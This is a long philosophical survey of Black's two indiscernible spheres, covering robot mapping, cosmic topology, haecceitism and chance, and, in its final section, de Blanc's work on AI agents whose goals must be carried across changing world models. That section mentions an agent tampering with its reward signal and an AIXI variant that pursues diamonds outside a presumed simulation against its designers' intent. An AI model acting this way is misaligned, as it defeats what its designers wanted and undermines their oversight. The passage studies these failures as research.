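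She might do better by acting at random. Suppose she tosses a coin and paints the sphere red for heads and blue for tails. If there is only one sphere, she will always find her own colour after two miles. If she has a twin whose coin is independent of hers, the colours will match half the time. The chance of $n$ matches in a row is then $(1/2)^n$, which is less than one in a million for twenty tosses. So a long run of matches would be excellent evidence against a twin with an independent coin, but no evidence against a twin whose coin had to land the same way as hers.

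The two models agree on everything that anyone observes in two cases. In the first, the universe has no observers, like the one B first described, so there are no observations to disagree about. In the second, every observer has a twin and nothing, including chance, ever makes the twins differ. The agreement is complete in this case because any history of the two-mile road can happen twice on a road twice as long. If influences pass only from each place to the next, every traveller on the longer road meets, at each step, exactly what the single traveller meets on the shorter one. The models disagree about what a lone observer finds. They also disagree about what a lone observer would find if one came to a universe without observers.

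Philosophers often call theories "empirically equivalent" when no observation can distinguish them. Magnus thinks the term doesn't fit this case. An astronaut who lands on her own planet can truly say "Here is Earth", and one who lands on a duplicate can't, so the theories disagree about something observable. We could remove the disagreement by translating "my Earth" as "an Earth", but then we would have one theory in two notations.

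The dilemma is a more serious problem for the terminology than for the astronaut. She can observe everything about the planet except whether it is hers, so "Here is Earth" goes beyond her evidence. Hacking could accept the translation because he thinks there is only one reality to describe. K would say the translation leaves out the fact in dispute.

### A robot among identical rooms

Computer scientists have solved a precise version of the marking problem. In *Robotic exploration as graph construction*, Dudek, Jenkin and colleagues (1991) considered a robot in an unknown network of places and paths. The robot can follow a path, recognise when it has reached a place, and number the exits, starting with the one it came in by. It can't measure distances or directions, and nothing distinguishes the places except their exits.

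In general, such a robot can't map its surroundings. If every place has two exits, a ring of three rooms and a ring of twenty look the same from inside, however long the robot drives. But the robot can map any network of this sort if it has a single marker that it can drop and pick up again. Dudek, Jenkin and colleagues, in *Map validation and robot self-location in a graph-like world*, set out the method:

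1. Keep a map of the known places, and a list of the exits still to try.
2. Take an exit from the list, follow it to the far end and drop the marker there.
3. Go back and visit every known place, looking for the marker.
4. If the marker isn't at any of them, the far end is a new place. Add it and the path to the map, and put its other exits on the list.
5. If the marker is at a known place, the path led there. To find out which exit of that place belongs to the path, move the marker to the near end, return to the far end, and try the exits until one of them leads straight to the marker.
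6. Stop when the list is empty.

With $N$ places, $M$ paths and at most $d$ exits from any place, the robot never has to travel along more than

$$5MN-N^2+2d(M-N+1)+2N+M$$

paths in total, counting repeats. In the worst case this grows as the cube of the number of places. Dudek and colleagues count journeys, not calculations, because driving takes a robot much longer than thinking. In a ring, $M=N$ and $d=2$, so the limit is $4N^2+3N+4$, which is 49 journeys for three rooms and 1,664 for twenty.

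Suppose instead that K hands the robot a map and tells it where it is on the map. With the marker, it can check the map in at most $4N^2+4M-4N-6$ journeys. For a ring of twenty rooms that makes 1,594, so checking K's count costs nearly as much as making a new one. (Dudek and colleagues leave out networks in which a path leads from a place back to itself, so L's single sphere isn't strictly one of their cases. They say that this only makes things simpler.)

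In a technical report with the same title as the 1991 paper, Dudek, Jenkin and colleagues (1988) also give methods for a robot with several markers, or with one for every place. In the second case, the robot could leave a different marker at each place, which amounts to naming them all.

The method depends on there being only one robot. Suppose two identical robots start on opposite sides of a ring of six rooms and move in step. When the first robot drops its marker in the fourth room, its twin drops an identical marker in the room where the first one started. The first robot finds that marker, mistakes it for its own, and adds the path to its map. Although it has followed the method correctly, it finishes with a ring of three rooms, which is the quotient of the actual ring.

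### Looking for repeats in the sky

We can't travel round the universe leaving paint marks, but light may already have gone round it. In 1900 the astronomer Karl Schwarzschild, whom Magnus quotes, imagined that we had found space to consist of countless cubes, each containing an exact copy of the Milky Way. He said we would be happier to think the copies illusory and to suppose that anyone who leaves a cube through one side re-enters it through the opposite side. In 1917 Willem de Sitter suggested that Einstein should treat opposite points of his spherical universe as the same point. Doing so turns two spheres at opposite points into one. Copi, Mihaylov and colleagues (2026), in *The Topology of the Universe*, say that from a modern point of view neither version is clearly preferable.

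Their review comes from the COMPACT collaboration, cosmologists who look for signs that space closes on itself. Astronomers first looked for repeated images of the same galaxies and other bright objects. Such repeats are hard to recognize because light that has taken a longer route shows an object at an earlier age and usually from a different side. Some astronomers therefore measured the distance between every pair of objects in a catalogue, hoping that one distance would turn up far more often than expected. But not every closed space would produce such an excess.

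A better method uses the cosmic microwave background, the light that escaped when the hot gas of the early universe became transparent. This light all left at about the same time, so the light reaching us now comes from a sphere around us that is about 90 billion light years across today. In a closed space we would also have "clones", images of ourselves at the far end of every straight path that leads back here. If the nearest clone is closer to us than the diameter of the sphere, our sphere and the clone's overlap in a circle. We see that circle in one direction and the clone sees it in another, but because the clone is us, we see it in both. The sky should therefore contain two circles with the same pattern of warm and cool spots around them.

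If $d_{\rm NC}$ is the distance to the nearest clone and $d_{\rm LSS}$ is the diameter of the sphere, the angle $\alpha$ from the centre of each circle to its edge is given by

$$\cos\alpha=\frac{d_{\rm NC}}{d_{\rm LSS}}.$$

The further away the clone is, the smaller the circles are, and they vanish when the two distances are equal. The match would never be perfect, because the gas was moving and dust and gravity affected the light on its way. A search also has to try every pair of centres, every radius and every rotation of one circle against the other, to within about a degree.

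Several groups searched the map made by NASA's WMAP satellite for matching circles. One apparent match turned out to be a software error. The final result was that our nearest clone must be more than 0.985 sphere diameters away, unless it is too close to the plane of our galaxy. At that distance the circles would have a radius of about ten degrees. The team for Europe's Planck satellite also found no matches, but it published a search only for circles on exactly opposite sides of the sky.

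The Planck team also used a method that doesn't need circles. A closed space has room for only certain waves, as a drum does, and this slightly changes how warm and cool spots are correlated across the whole sky. For the few shapes the team tried, this method raised the limit to about 1.03 diameters. Copi and colleagues estimate that a full analysis of the Planck data could reach 1.05, and that the planned LiteBIRD satellite might reach 1.2. Some flat spaces could in principle be told apart from an endless space up to about 1.3. The calculations behind that figure include *Cosmic topology. Part IIb. Eigenmodes, correlation matrices, and detectability* (2025), which covers spaces where a left-hand glove could make a round trip and return as a right-hand one. COMPACT has since published *Cosmic topology. Part Va. Information content of the observable Universe* (2026) and *Cosmic topology. Part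 IId. Eigenmodes and correlation matrices of lens spaces* (2026). Lens spaces are a family of folded spherical spaces that includes de Sitter's.

These limits apply only to journeys that start and end here. In most closed spaces, the length of the shortest round trip depends on where you start. Copi and colleagues report that the shortest trip from somewhere else in a flat universe could be six times shorter than ours, and in one kind of space it could be shorter by any factor.

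If someone did find matching circles, K could say that they came from two regions of a larger space in which everything happens twice, and that our twins were looking at the same circles. K's exact repetition and L's closed space would both produce circles, so the searches have ruled out both equally firmly at these distances. Finding circles would show that one or the other was true. The philosopher David Malament distinguishes this kind of choice, which we can always keep open by supposing that distant events are duplicates, from one that remains open even when we keep all our most trusted theories.

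Ryan (2024), in *Cosmic topology, underdetermination, and spatial infinity*, thinks we face a choice of the second sort, because space could be endless or could close up far beyond anything we can see. Ryan argues that these can't be one universe under two descriptions, since only one contains an infinite amount of matter. That seems right, but it doesn't refute Hacking. An endless space need not repeat itself, and if it doesn't, a traveller who went far enough would find different things in the two universes. We can't tell which universe we live in because we can't go and look, whereas K and L would still disagree after a traveller had been everywhere.

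### Two identical worlds

If cosmologists found circles, they would conclude that space is closed. Hans Reichenbach gave the best-known argument for drawing that kind of conclusion in a 1928 book.

In *The Philosophy of Space & Time* (English edition 1958), Reichenbach argues that measurements alone can't tell us the geometry of space. We could always keep Euclid's geometry by supposing that a "universal force" stretches and shrinks things as they move. Such a force affects every material in the same way and passes through every wall, so nobody could detect it directly. But a universal force can't turn one sphere into two. Shrader, in *Causal and Geometric Relations*, retells the story Reichenbach used to show this.

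A man climbs through what seems to be a nest of spherical shells. The second shell is smaller than the first, so he thinks he is going inwards. But the third is as large as the first, and the fourth is larger still. The fifth is the same size as the first and has his own house on it, just as he left it. He can keep Euclid's geometry by supposing that he and his measuring rod shrink on the way, and that the fifth shell is a second world in which everything on the first happens again. Or he can suppose that space closes up like the surface of a ring, and that the fifth shell is the first.

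The shrinking is a universal force, which Reichenbach thinks we are free to assume or not. The second world is harder to accept, because whatever happens on one shell has to happen on the other at the same time, although nothing passes between them to cause this. Reichenbach calls this a causal anomaly. If we require causes to act only on what is next to them, and allow no such anomalies, the man must conclude that he is at home. Reichenbach thinks that without some rule like this, the question of how space is connected has no definite answer.

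Shrader calls the anomaly a kind of pre-established harmony. Leibniz used this phrase for the way God makes the perceptions of separate monads agree, although no monad acts on any other. So L, who speaks for Leibniz, can't easily call such a harmony absurd.

Shrader also objects to the rule, using a case in which each shell is smaller than the one before and the man arrives at the fifth as a giant in a tiny copy of his own world. Euclidean space requires no universal force but contains a series of coordinated worlds, while the closed space contains only one world but requires a universal force that made him grow. The man can't avoid both the force and the coordination, so Reichenbach can't tell him always to do so. Shrader adds that what counts as an anomaly depends on which causal laws we accept. These objections weaken the claim that the rule makes the shape of space a plain matter of fact,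 but the coordination is still just as surprising in the original story, where the closed space needs no force.

### What kind of reason this is

Magnus accepts Reichenbach's main point and tries to strengthen it. A two-Earth theory needs a "rule of repetition" to keep the Earths in step, and a one-Earth theory doesn't. Magnus concludes that when both theories use the same type of space, the two-Earth theory is the one-Earth theory with something added, so it must always be less well supported. This isn't quite right, because the one-Earth theory also says that there is only one Earth. The two-Earth theory denies this, so it can't be the one-Earth theory with something added.

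He also argues that infinite repetition would let people send messages faster than light. If you write "Hello!" on an envelope, your doubles write it on theirs at the same moment, so you have greeted them all. But you have told them nothing they weren't already writing. If the copies started out alike and the laws leave nothing to chance, they will stay alike without influencing each other. Magnus replies that such a starting point is as odd as a special law, and that it picks out a privileged standard of simultaneity, which fits poorly with relativity. The second objection also counts against the closed space because, as Copi and colleagues point out, a space that closes on itself picks out a universal standard of simultaneity too.

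The remaining reason to prefer the closed space is explanatory. No observation favours it, but if space is closed, everything matches because there is only one of everything. This is a better reason than a general appeal to simplicity. In Magnus's story, the astronaut tells the court that one Earth is simpler than many, and the prosecutor answers that many Earths involve no new *kinds* of thing and that endless space is simpler than closed space. Reichenbach's argument depends on how many agreements are left unexplained, not on how many things or kinds there are.

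The argument's strength therefore depends on how much has to match. Two Battles of Waterloo would have to match in an enormous number of details. Two smooth iron spheres seem to need hardly any matching, but a mile-wide ball of real iron contains about $2\times10^{38}$ atoms, and each would need a partner in exactly the matching place. In either case, the argument is about what an inhabitant should believe. B needs only the *possibility* of two indiscernible spheres, and an incredible coincidence is still possible.

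Hacking might find the argument more useful, because L still needs one-sphere laws that are at least as simple as K's. Whether Reichenbach can supply them depends on whether the laws involve chance. If they don't, K's copies stay in step once they start in step, so only the starting arrangement needs coordinating. K's local laws are then the same as L's and equally simple, which suits Hacking's view that both descriptions are correct. If the laws do involve chance, K needs a further law to make chance events turn out the same way in each copy, so L's laws are simpler. But then simplicity favors the one-sphere space, and Hacking can no longer say the choice is a matter of taste.

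Even this advantage exists only in universes that fold up smoothly, such as the closed roads and the spherical space. In the Euclidean universe that most readers of Black imagine, L has to add a law for what happens at the wall, the axis or the abnormal point. K can reasonably say that two matching spheres are easier to believe in than such a law.

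## What a goal about "this sphere" can be about

Suppose K is right and there are two spheres. Someone could then want one of them, and not the other, to survive. For that goal to be definite, something has to connect it to Castor rather than Pollux. B complained that nobody could name either sphere, and the same difficulty arises for goals about one of them.

| How the goal fixes on a sphere | What this needs | Symmetrical universe, nobody in it | Symmetrical universe, every observer has a twin |
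|---|---|---|---|
| Description | A pure property that only one sphere has | Fails | Fails |
| Thisness | A basic fact about which sphere is which | There is such a fact, but nobody there to have the goal | Works, if something connects the goal to the thisness |
| Pointing | Somebody beside the sphere | Fails | Works for each twin |
| Arbitrary choice ("let a be one of them") | A name that refers to one sphere although nothing makes it do so | Works from outside, but nobody can know which sphere it names | The same |

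### Descriptions and thisnesses

A description such as "the sphere with the red mark" has to fit exactly one sphere. No such description does in Black's universe, because the two spheres share every pure property.

Even when only one sphere has a mark, describing the sphere by its mark may not capture what a person wants. Suppose you paint a sphere red and want "the red sphere" to survive. If you only want whichever sphere is red to survive, you can improve your chances by moving the paint to the safer sphere. If that seems like cheating, your goal was about the sphere itself, and the paint was just your way of finding it. Other descriptions make the goal too easy. When exactly one sphere is going to decay, "the sphere that will survive" describes the other one, which is bound to survive.

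A goal could instead be about Castor, regardless of what Castor is like. This requires a basic fact about which sphere is Castor, the kind of fact defenders of basic distinctness accept. A perfectly symmetrical universe could contain such a fact, but the fact alone doesn't give anyone a way to think about Castor.

Adams offers two explanations of how we can use the names "Castor" and "Pollux", and they have very different consequences for goals. On the "sober" explanation, the names are informal variables. "Castor is two miles from Pollux" means that there are two iron spheres, x and y, and x is two miles from y. That is enough to describe the universe. But "Castor survives" then means that there are two spheres and one of them survives, which is true whichever one survives.

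The "imaginative" explanation is that both spheres have inhabitants and we are speaking the language of the people on Castor. The people on Pollux speak an exactly similar language, in which "Castor" names Pollux. Each of these names picks out one sphere, but only because the speakers are on the spheres.

### An observer with a twin

Someone standing beside a sphere can point at it and say "this one". A lone visitor breaks the symmetry, as B complained, so she could replace "this sphere" with a purely qualitative description.

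Adams's observer has an exact twin on the other sphere, so she has no description that fits only her own sphere. When the twins both say "this sphere" at the same moment, each means the one under her own feet. In a symmetrical universe, pointing can therefore pick out a sphere that a description can't.

But the odd result is that if each twin wants "this sphere" to survive, their goals are exactly alike, yet only one of them gets what she wants if one sphere is destroyed. A complete general description of the universe would include the fact that one twin was disappointed, but the woman on Castor could not learn from it whether she was the one.

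### Let a be one of them

Even if nobody is there to point at a sphere, a person outside the universe might say "let a be one of the spheres", as people do in proofs. Breckenridge and Magidor argue in *Arbitrary Reference* that such a name refers to one particular, ordinary thing. On their view, if you say "let n be an arbitrary number", n might be 58 or 2,345,043, but you don't know which and can't find out.

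Breckenridge and Magidor hold that nothing about your behaviour, your brain or your surroundings determines which number it is. Suppose that Jill says "Let Pierre be an arbitrary Frenchman" in two possible universes that match in everything except what words refer to. "Pierre" might refer to Jacques Chirac in one and Nicolas Sarkozy in the other. Elgin thought this sort of answer commits us to too much, but Breckenridge and Magidor accept many of those commitments. They deny that the way we use words fixes what the words refer to, and they compare our ignorance about Pierre to our ignorance of how a chancy coin will land.

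They list reference to indiscernible things among the possible uses of their theory. Arbitrary names are useful in proofs because we don't know which number n is. We can't rely on anything peculiar to it, so what we prove about n is true of every number. But the same ignorance makes arbitrary names nearly useless in goals. A goal that *a* should survive and the other sphere should not depends on which sphere *a* is, and we don't know that. Nobody could act to favour *a* over the other sphere, or ever find out whether *a* had survived.

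*A Counterexample to the Breckenridge-Magidor Account of Instantial Reasoning* (Haze 2016) also challenges the theory as an account of proofs, using the case of things that nobody ever refers to. We can reason about them by saying "let a be one of them", but "a" can't refer to one, because then somebody would have referred to it. Black's spheres could easily be such things.

Breckenridge, in *Existential Instantiation, Arbitrary Reference and Supposition*, has since given up the original account of these proofs, partly for this reason and partly because we reason the same way about things that couldn't exist. He tentatively suggests that "a" refers to something that *supposedly* has the property in question. Some of these supposed things last only as long as the supposition, much as some philosophers think authors create fictional characters. If that is right, a goal about *a* in Black's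 imagined universe is like hoping that one of two twins in a novel survives when the author has written nothing to distinguish them.

### One sphere will decay

Suppose the woman on Castor knows that exactly one sphere will decay tonight, and that either is equally likely to. She wants this sphere to survive.

If thisness is basic, there are two possible outcomes. Either Pollux decays or Castor does, and each outcome has a chance of 1/2. We can express her goal with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how good it is by her lights. Let it be 1 if Pollux decays and 0 if Castor decays. Before the decay, her expected utility is

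$$\tfrac12\cdot 1+\tfrac12\cdot 0=\tfrac12.$$

Now suppose that there are only qualitative worlds. The two outcomes have the same general description, namely that one of two exactly similar spheres decays and the other survives. So there is just one outcome, $q$, with a chance of 1. Her goal requires

$$u(\text{Pollux decays})>u(\text{Castor decays}),$$

but both sides are equal to $u(q)$, so no function of this kind can express it. If $u(q)$ is 1, she can't fail, and if it is 0, she can't succeed. We might choose 1/2, which is the right expected utility before the decay. But it would still be 1/2 afterwards, whether or not she had a sphere to stand on.

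The function can still express general goals, such as the survival of at least one sphere. Someone who believes only in qualitative worlds might say that those are the only goals worth having. But qualitative worlds also make it hard to describe the chances.

### Kment's argument from chance

Haecceitists believe that two possible worlds can match in every qualitative fact and still differ in which thing is which, and anti-haecceitists deny this. Kment, in *Haecceitism, Chance, and Counterfactuals*, argues that anti-haecceitists get the chances wrong. His example has two particles in matching halves of a symmetrical universe, but we can use the spheres. Let each have an independent chance of 1/2 of decaying this year. As with the two radioactive atoms, the chances should be 1/4 for neither, 1/2 for exactly one and 1/4 for both. (Tonight's decay is the middle case.)

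Anti-haecceitists usually rely on Lewis's counterpart theory, and say that Castor decays in a world if Castor has a counterpart there that decays. But Castor and Pollux have exactly matching pasts. For every way the future could go, there is another in which they exchange fates, and the anti-haecceitist says that these are the same world. So each sphere in that world is a counterpart of both Castor and Pollux. If we add up the chances of the worlds where Castor has a counterpart of the right kind, we get

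$$P(\text{Castor decays})=\tfrac12+\tfrac14=\tfrac34,$$

$$P(\text{Castor survives})=\tfrac14+\tfrac12=\tfrac34.$$

Both should have been 1/2, and they add up to more than 1. In the middle case, Castor is certain to decay and also certain to survive.

The anti-haecceitist could say that Castor decays in a world only if *all* of Castor's counterparts there decay. Then the chances of decaying and surviving are both 1/4, and in the middle case Castor has no chance of either. The anti-haecceitist could also apply the first rule to "decays" and count Castor as surviving in every other world. The chances are then 3/4 and 1/4, which add up to 1. But the chances swap if we apply the rule to "survives" first, and the chance that a sphere decays can't depend on which word we start with.

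An anti-haecceitist might object that "Castor has a chance of 1/2" already brings in a thisness. Kment has a good answer, which is that we can make the general claim that there are two spheres and *each of them* has a chance of 1/2 of decaying. L can escape the argument by denying that there are two spheres, and Kment allows that the argument doesn't apply to people who accept the Identity of Indiscernibles. The argument is a problem for people who accept two indiscernible spheres but believe only in qualitative worlds.

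### One world with two possibilities

Lewis could reply that "Possibilities are not always possible worlds". Russell (2013), in *Possible Worlds and the Objective World*, explains this with an example. Perhaps, when you finish reading, the universe will be wiped out and the last 14 billion years will happen again exactly as before. Or perhaps this has already happened, and you are living in the second run. These seem to be two different possibilities, but they have the same qualitative description. Lewis says that a single possible world contains two people who are both your counterparts, and each represents a different way things could be for you.

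Lewis called this "cheap haecceitism", because it gives us the extra possibilities without any extra worlds. In the decay example, the single world $q$ contains a surviving sphere $s$ and a decayed sphere $d$. We match Castor and Pollux with them as a pair, and there are two ways to do it:

$$\langle\text{Castor},\text{Pollux}\rangle\mapsto\langle s,d\rangle\quad\text{or}\quad\langle d,s\rangle.$$

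Each possibility has a chance of 1/2, and a utility function over the possibilities can give 1 to the first and 0 to the second. Matching the spheres in pairs also keeps us from counting both as the survivor.

Kment agrees that this gets the chances right, but asks why we shouldn't call these possibilities the possible worlds. We wanted possible worlds so that we could talk about what could happen and how likely it is, and the possibilities now let us do that. If they are the worlds, then worlds can differ in which sphere is which without differing in any quality, and the view that was meant to avoid such differences accepts them after all. Lewis could answer that his worlds have a better claim to the name because they are real, concrete universes, but very few philosophers believe in those.

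Russell gives a better answer. He uses "possible world" for a way the objective facts could be, and says that several possibilities can present the same facts from different perspectives. On the usual interpretation of relativity, for example, there is no objective fact about how long something is, because length depends on a frame of reference, but it's still correct to say that some redwoods are over a hundred metres tall. Similarly, the woman on Castor can correctly say that her sphere might or might not survive, although the objective facts are the same in both possibilities.

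Her goal then makes sense, but there is no objective fact about whether she achieves it. Russell claims only that this account of particular things is coherent, not that it is right.

Murphy thinks it has the much more serious consequence that if there are no objective facts about particular spheres, it can't be an objective fact that there are spheres. Someone who watches one of the spheres might name it "Ursula". If it is an objective fact that he sees a sphere that lasts for a second, there must surely be some particular sphere that he objectively sees. Murphy considers a demon who keeps replacing the sphere so quickly that the observer may not be seeing any particular one, but then no sphere lasts for the whole second. A bundle theorist might accept that there are really only qualities, but K, who insists on two spheres, can hardly agree.

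### Putting a mark on the sphere

We can also represent the woman's goal by marking which person in a possible world is her. Lewis used such "centred worlds" to represent beliefs about oneself. Ninan (2012), in *Counterfactual attitudes and multi-centered worlds*, illustrates them with Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library who touches his face and realises that he has a moustache. Lingens doesn't know his own name, and he may have no description of himself that he can trust. On Lewis's account, he believes something that is true of a person $x$ in a world $w$ if and only if $x$ has a moustache in $w$.

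This works even if the universe contains an exact copy of everything. The content of Lingens's belief is entirely general, but whether the belief is true depends on whether *Lingens* has a moustache. In the same way, we can represent the woman's goal as

$$\{(w,x):\text{the sphere that } x \text{ stands on survives in } w\}.$$

Her twin's goal is the same set. If $s$ is the sphere that survives, only the person on $s$ gets what she wants.

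Ninan explains why the belief that this sphere will survive can't be represented by the set of worlds in which Castor survives, though using that set might seem a simpler way to represent the goal too. Suppose that Castor has to be made of iron to exist. Then Castor is iron in every world in that set, so anyone who believed that this sphere would survive would automatically believe that it was iron. But a person with that belief might think the sphere was nickel. Using a mark avoids this problem, because whatever represents her sphere in another world needn't be Castor or made of iron.

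One mark isn't always enough. Suppose that the woman's sphere decays, and she wishes that it had survived and that she had never set foot on it. In the situation she wishes for, "the sphere I am standing on" doesn't pick it out. Ninan holds that imagining, dreaming and wishing cause trouble of this general kind, and proposes worlds with several marked individuals, each representing something from the thinker's world. With a second mark, $y$, for the sphere, we can write her wish as

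$$\{(w,x,y):y\text{ survives in }w\text{ and }x\text{ never stands on }y\}.$$

Schwarz, in *Ninan on imagination and multi-centred worlds*, calls the problem with the simpler account only an "alleged" one.

The marks show how two people with exactly similar minds can have goals that succeed in different circumstances. But Ninan's marks represent things the thinker is acquainted with, and nobody is acquainted with either sphere in the universe that B first described. The marks also don't settle whether moving the mark from one sphere to the other changes the facts, as haecceitists can say, or only our perspective on them, as Russell's cheap haecceitists can say.

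### Whether it makes sense to care

Adams has the best example of a reason to care. For the woman on Castor, one outcome is that she is annihilated, and the other is that somebody else is. Telling her that the universe will have the same qualities either way would not comfort her. The same is true when we care about others. If your daughter had an exact double on the other sphere, you would want your daughter to survive, and learning that the double was equally funny and clever wouldn't change that.

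On the other side, anything that makes Castor worth saving makes Pollux worth saving too. Leibniz argued that God could have no reason to put the material universe in one place rather than another if the relations between bodies stayed the same. God would likewise have no reason to save Castor rather than Pollux. Someone who cares which sphere survives may then be like someone who hopes that the universe as a whole is at rest, and the right theory would include no such fact to hope for. On this view, qualitative worlds are better for leaving out the goal, just as later physics was better for leaving out absolute velocity.

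The comparison with velocity works well if Castor and Pollux had been exchanged from the beginning, along with everyone on them. Nobody would notice, and it's hard to see why anyone should mind. The comparison works less well for the decay, because the woman on Castor would notice whether her own sphere decayed. The two outcomes look alike only if we consider everyone's observations together, since in both outcomes one twin sees her sphere survive and the other doesn't. We may still have to treat them as one scenario under Spekkens's rule, but it doesn't follow that she should be indifferent to which observer she is.

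A believer in qualitative worlds could try to explain her interest without thisnesses. Russell suggests that there may be a purely qualitative way to redescribe what it makes sense to care about, and the centred goal is an obvious candidate. It contains no names and is the same for both twins. But whether the goal is met depends on which twin we ask about, so it doesn't determine how good the world is as a whole.

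Russell also wonders whether we can reasonably care about matters that aren't objective facts. We seem to already. Some philosophers deny that "torture is wrong" states an objective fact, but they can still care whether torture is wrong. If that is reasonable, the woman can want her sphere to survive even if cheap haecceitism is true. Someone who finds this answer too weak for a matter of life and death has a reason to believe in thisnesses. I doubt the reason is decisive, because our fear of death might not be a good guide to what exists.

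Having only general goals doesn't avoid the problem either. Kment imagines two contortionists, Fred and Twin-Fred, whose lives match exactly until breakfast, when Fred chooses coffee and Twin-Fred chooses tea. God has arranged for the world to become a paradise if at least two contortionists drink tea. Fred says, "If only I had had tea!" and he is surely right. But Twin-Fred is a counterpart of Fred who had tea, and no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself. So the anti-haecceitist has to count the actual world, which isn't a paradise, among the closest worlds where Fred has tea.

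Lewis's possibilities can solve this problem too, and Fred needs something like them to choose well. He wants only paradise, which is as general as a goal can be, but he has to know what would happen if *he* drank the tea.

The case for caring which sphere survives is weakest for someone outside a universe that contains only iron. Adams's example is persuasive because there is a person on Castor. Without her, nobody is left for whom it matters which sphere decays. An outsider who can save only one sphere has a good reason to save one of them, and can pick either, as we pick a tin from a shelf of identical tins. If thisness is basic, the outsider can also want to save Castor in particular without being mistaken about the facts, but nothing about Castor explains that preference.

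## Carrying the goal between models that count differently

Someone who wants this sphere to survive may come to think there is only one sphere, having thought there were two. She then has to decide what her goal now means. Peter de Blanc described the general problem for artificial agents in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). Such an agent uses a model of the world to predict the results of its actions, and its utility function assigns a number to each state of that model. If the agent adopts a better model with different states, the function doesn't assign numbers to them, and the agent can't plan until they have numbers.

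De Blanc's example is an agent that uses only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. In quantum physics atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined, so a quantum model may contain nothing for the old goal to refer to. One possible solution is to give the agent a goal about its own sensory input, which every model has to predict. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has such a goal, since it maximises a reward signal. De Blanc rejects this solution because people who build an agent want it to change the outside world, and an agent whose only goal is to receive a signal may tamper with the signal.

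### De Blanc's procedure

De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to some state, and that state produces a sensor reading. A matrix $T^x$ gives the chance of moving from any state to any other after action $x$, and a matrix $A$ gives the chance of each reading in each state. Let 0 mark the old model and 1 the new one. The procedure is then as follows:

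1. Look for a map $\phi$ that sends each new state to an old state, or to several old states with a probability for each. Look also for a map back, which de Blanc writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse.
2. For each action, translate a new state into the old model, work out the result there, and translate the result back. Compare this with the new model's own prediction. Then do the same in the other direction.
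3. Compare the sensor readings that the two models predict for matching states.
4. Add up the mismatches, and adjust both maps until the total is as small as possible.
5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to, $U'(s)=\sum_t\phi(t\mid s)\,U(t)$.

The total in step 4 is

$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi\big)+D\big(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi\big)+\sum_x D\big(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi\,T_1^x\phi^{-1}\big)+D\big(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}\big).$$

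Here $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is the sum of $P\log(P/Q)$ over all the entries of the two matrices. It is zero when the matrices match, and infinite when an entry of $Q$ is zero but the corresponding entry of $P$ is not. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in the sensor terms, which makes the sizes of the matrices disagree, so the version above follows his description in words.) A total of zero would make the models bisimilar, and a small total means they nearly are.

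De Blanc tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best map sent each end to the matching end, the new second square to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It sent the new middle square to the old second or third, with a probability of about one half each. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

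The averaging also works well for a goal that comes in degrees. If the four old squares had utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones get 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. Translating the middle square there and back returns it only 28 per cent of the time, so de Blanc is too generous in saying that the round trip nearly recovers a state. This loss does no harm when the goal is to reach an end square.

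### When two maps fit equally well

De Blanc doesn't discuss spheres, so the sphere calculations from here on are this reference's own illustration. Suppose each of Black's spheres is either polished or rusty. The two-sphere model then has four states: both polished, only Castor polished, only Pollux polished, and both rusty. Suppose also that an agent outside the universe has a sensor that reports how many spheres are polished, and that the agent can only wait. The agent then receives a "new" model identical to the old one.

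One map with a perfect score of zero sends every state to itself. Another exchanges the two mixed states, and it also scores zero because swapping the spheres changes neither the sensor's readings nor the effect of waiting. But if the agent wanted Castor polished, the second map changes its goal to having Pollux polished.

De Blanc gives no rule for choosing between the two maps. He requires $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of the states, and the two maps differ only in the names "Castor" and "Pollux". He also requires $\phi$ to match identical models perfectly, which both maps do. His computer search started from random maps, found several that no small change would improve, and kept the best result of ten runs. With the spheres, it would keep whichever perfect map it happened to reach.

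An even mixture of the two maps would be fairer, but it scores worse than either map alone, so the procedure selects one of them arbitrarily. Waiting leaves a mixed state unchanged, but translating it to the other model and back through the mixture gives an even chance of each mixed state. The penalty is one bit for each of the two mixed states in each direction, or four bits in all.

None of this matters to an agent that wants at least one sphere polished, or wants both polished, since exchanging the spheres doesn't affect those goals. The tie also disappears if the agent stands beside a sphere and its sensor measures that sphere's condition, because exchanging the spheres would then change the readings. The agent is again picking out a sphere by pointing, which works for the same reason it did for the woman on Castor.

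### Merging two spheres into one

Suppose the agent is beside a sphere and calls it "this one". The one-sphere model has only two states, polished and rusty. A single sphere can't be both at once, so the two-sphere model's mixed states have no counterpart in the one-sphere model.

| This one, that one | Matching one-sphere state | "This one polished" | "At least one polished" | "Both polished" | "This one polished, that one rusty" |
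|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished, polished | Polished | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Polished, rusty | None | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rusty, polished | None | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rusty, rusty | Rusty | No | No | No | No |

An agent that gives up the second sphere needs only the first and last rows. In each of these rows, the goals "this one polished", "at least one polished" and "both polished" are either all met or all unmet. So the agent now wants the sphere polished, whichever goal it had, and nobody has to decide which of the three it meant.

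The goal in the last column fares worse because it is false in both of the remaining rows. Once the agent is certain that there is one sphere, it can't get what it wants and has no reason to do one thing rather than another. If it still gives a chance of one in a thousand to there being two spheres, that chance decides all of its behaviour, because nothing it does matters in the other 999 cases.

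The essay *Ontology identification* describes an agent with the same problem, a variant of AIXI whose goal is to make diamonds. It can consider only universes made of classical atoms, and its designers define a diamond as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. When it meets evidence of quantum physics, its best explanation is that a giant computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. It then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer and places no value on the diamonds its designers had in mind.

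### Splitting one sphere into two

In the other direction, the agent starts with a model that has one sphere, wants that sphere polished, and learns that there are two. It should be pleased if both are polished and displeased if both are rusty. But its old goal didn't cover cases where one is polished and the other is rusty, so "this one polished", "at least one polished" and "both polished" all fit that goal equally well, and they can now lead to different actions.

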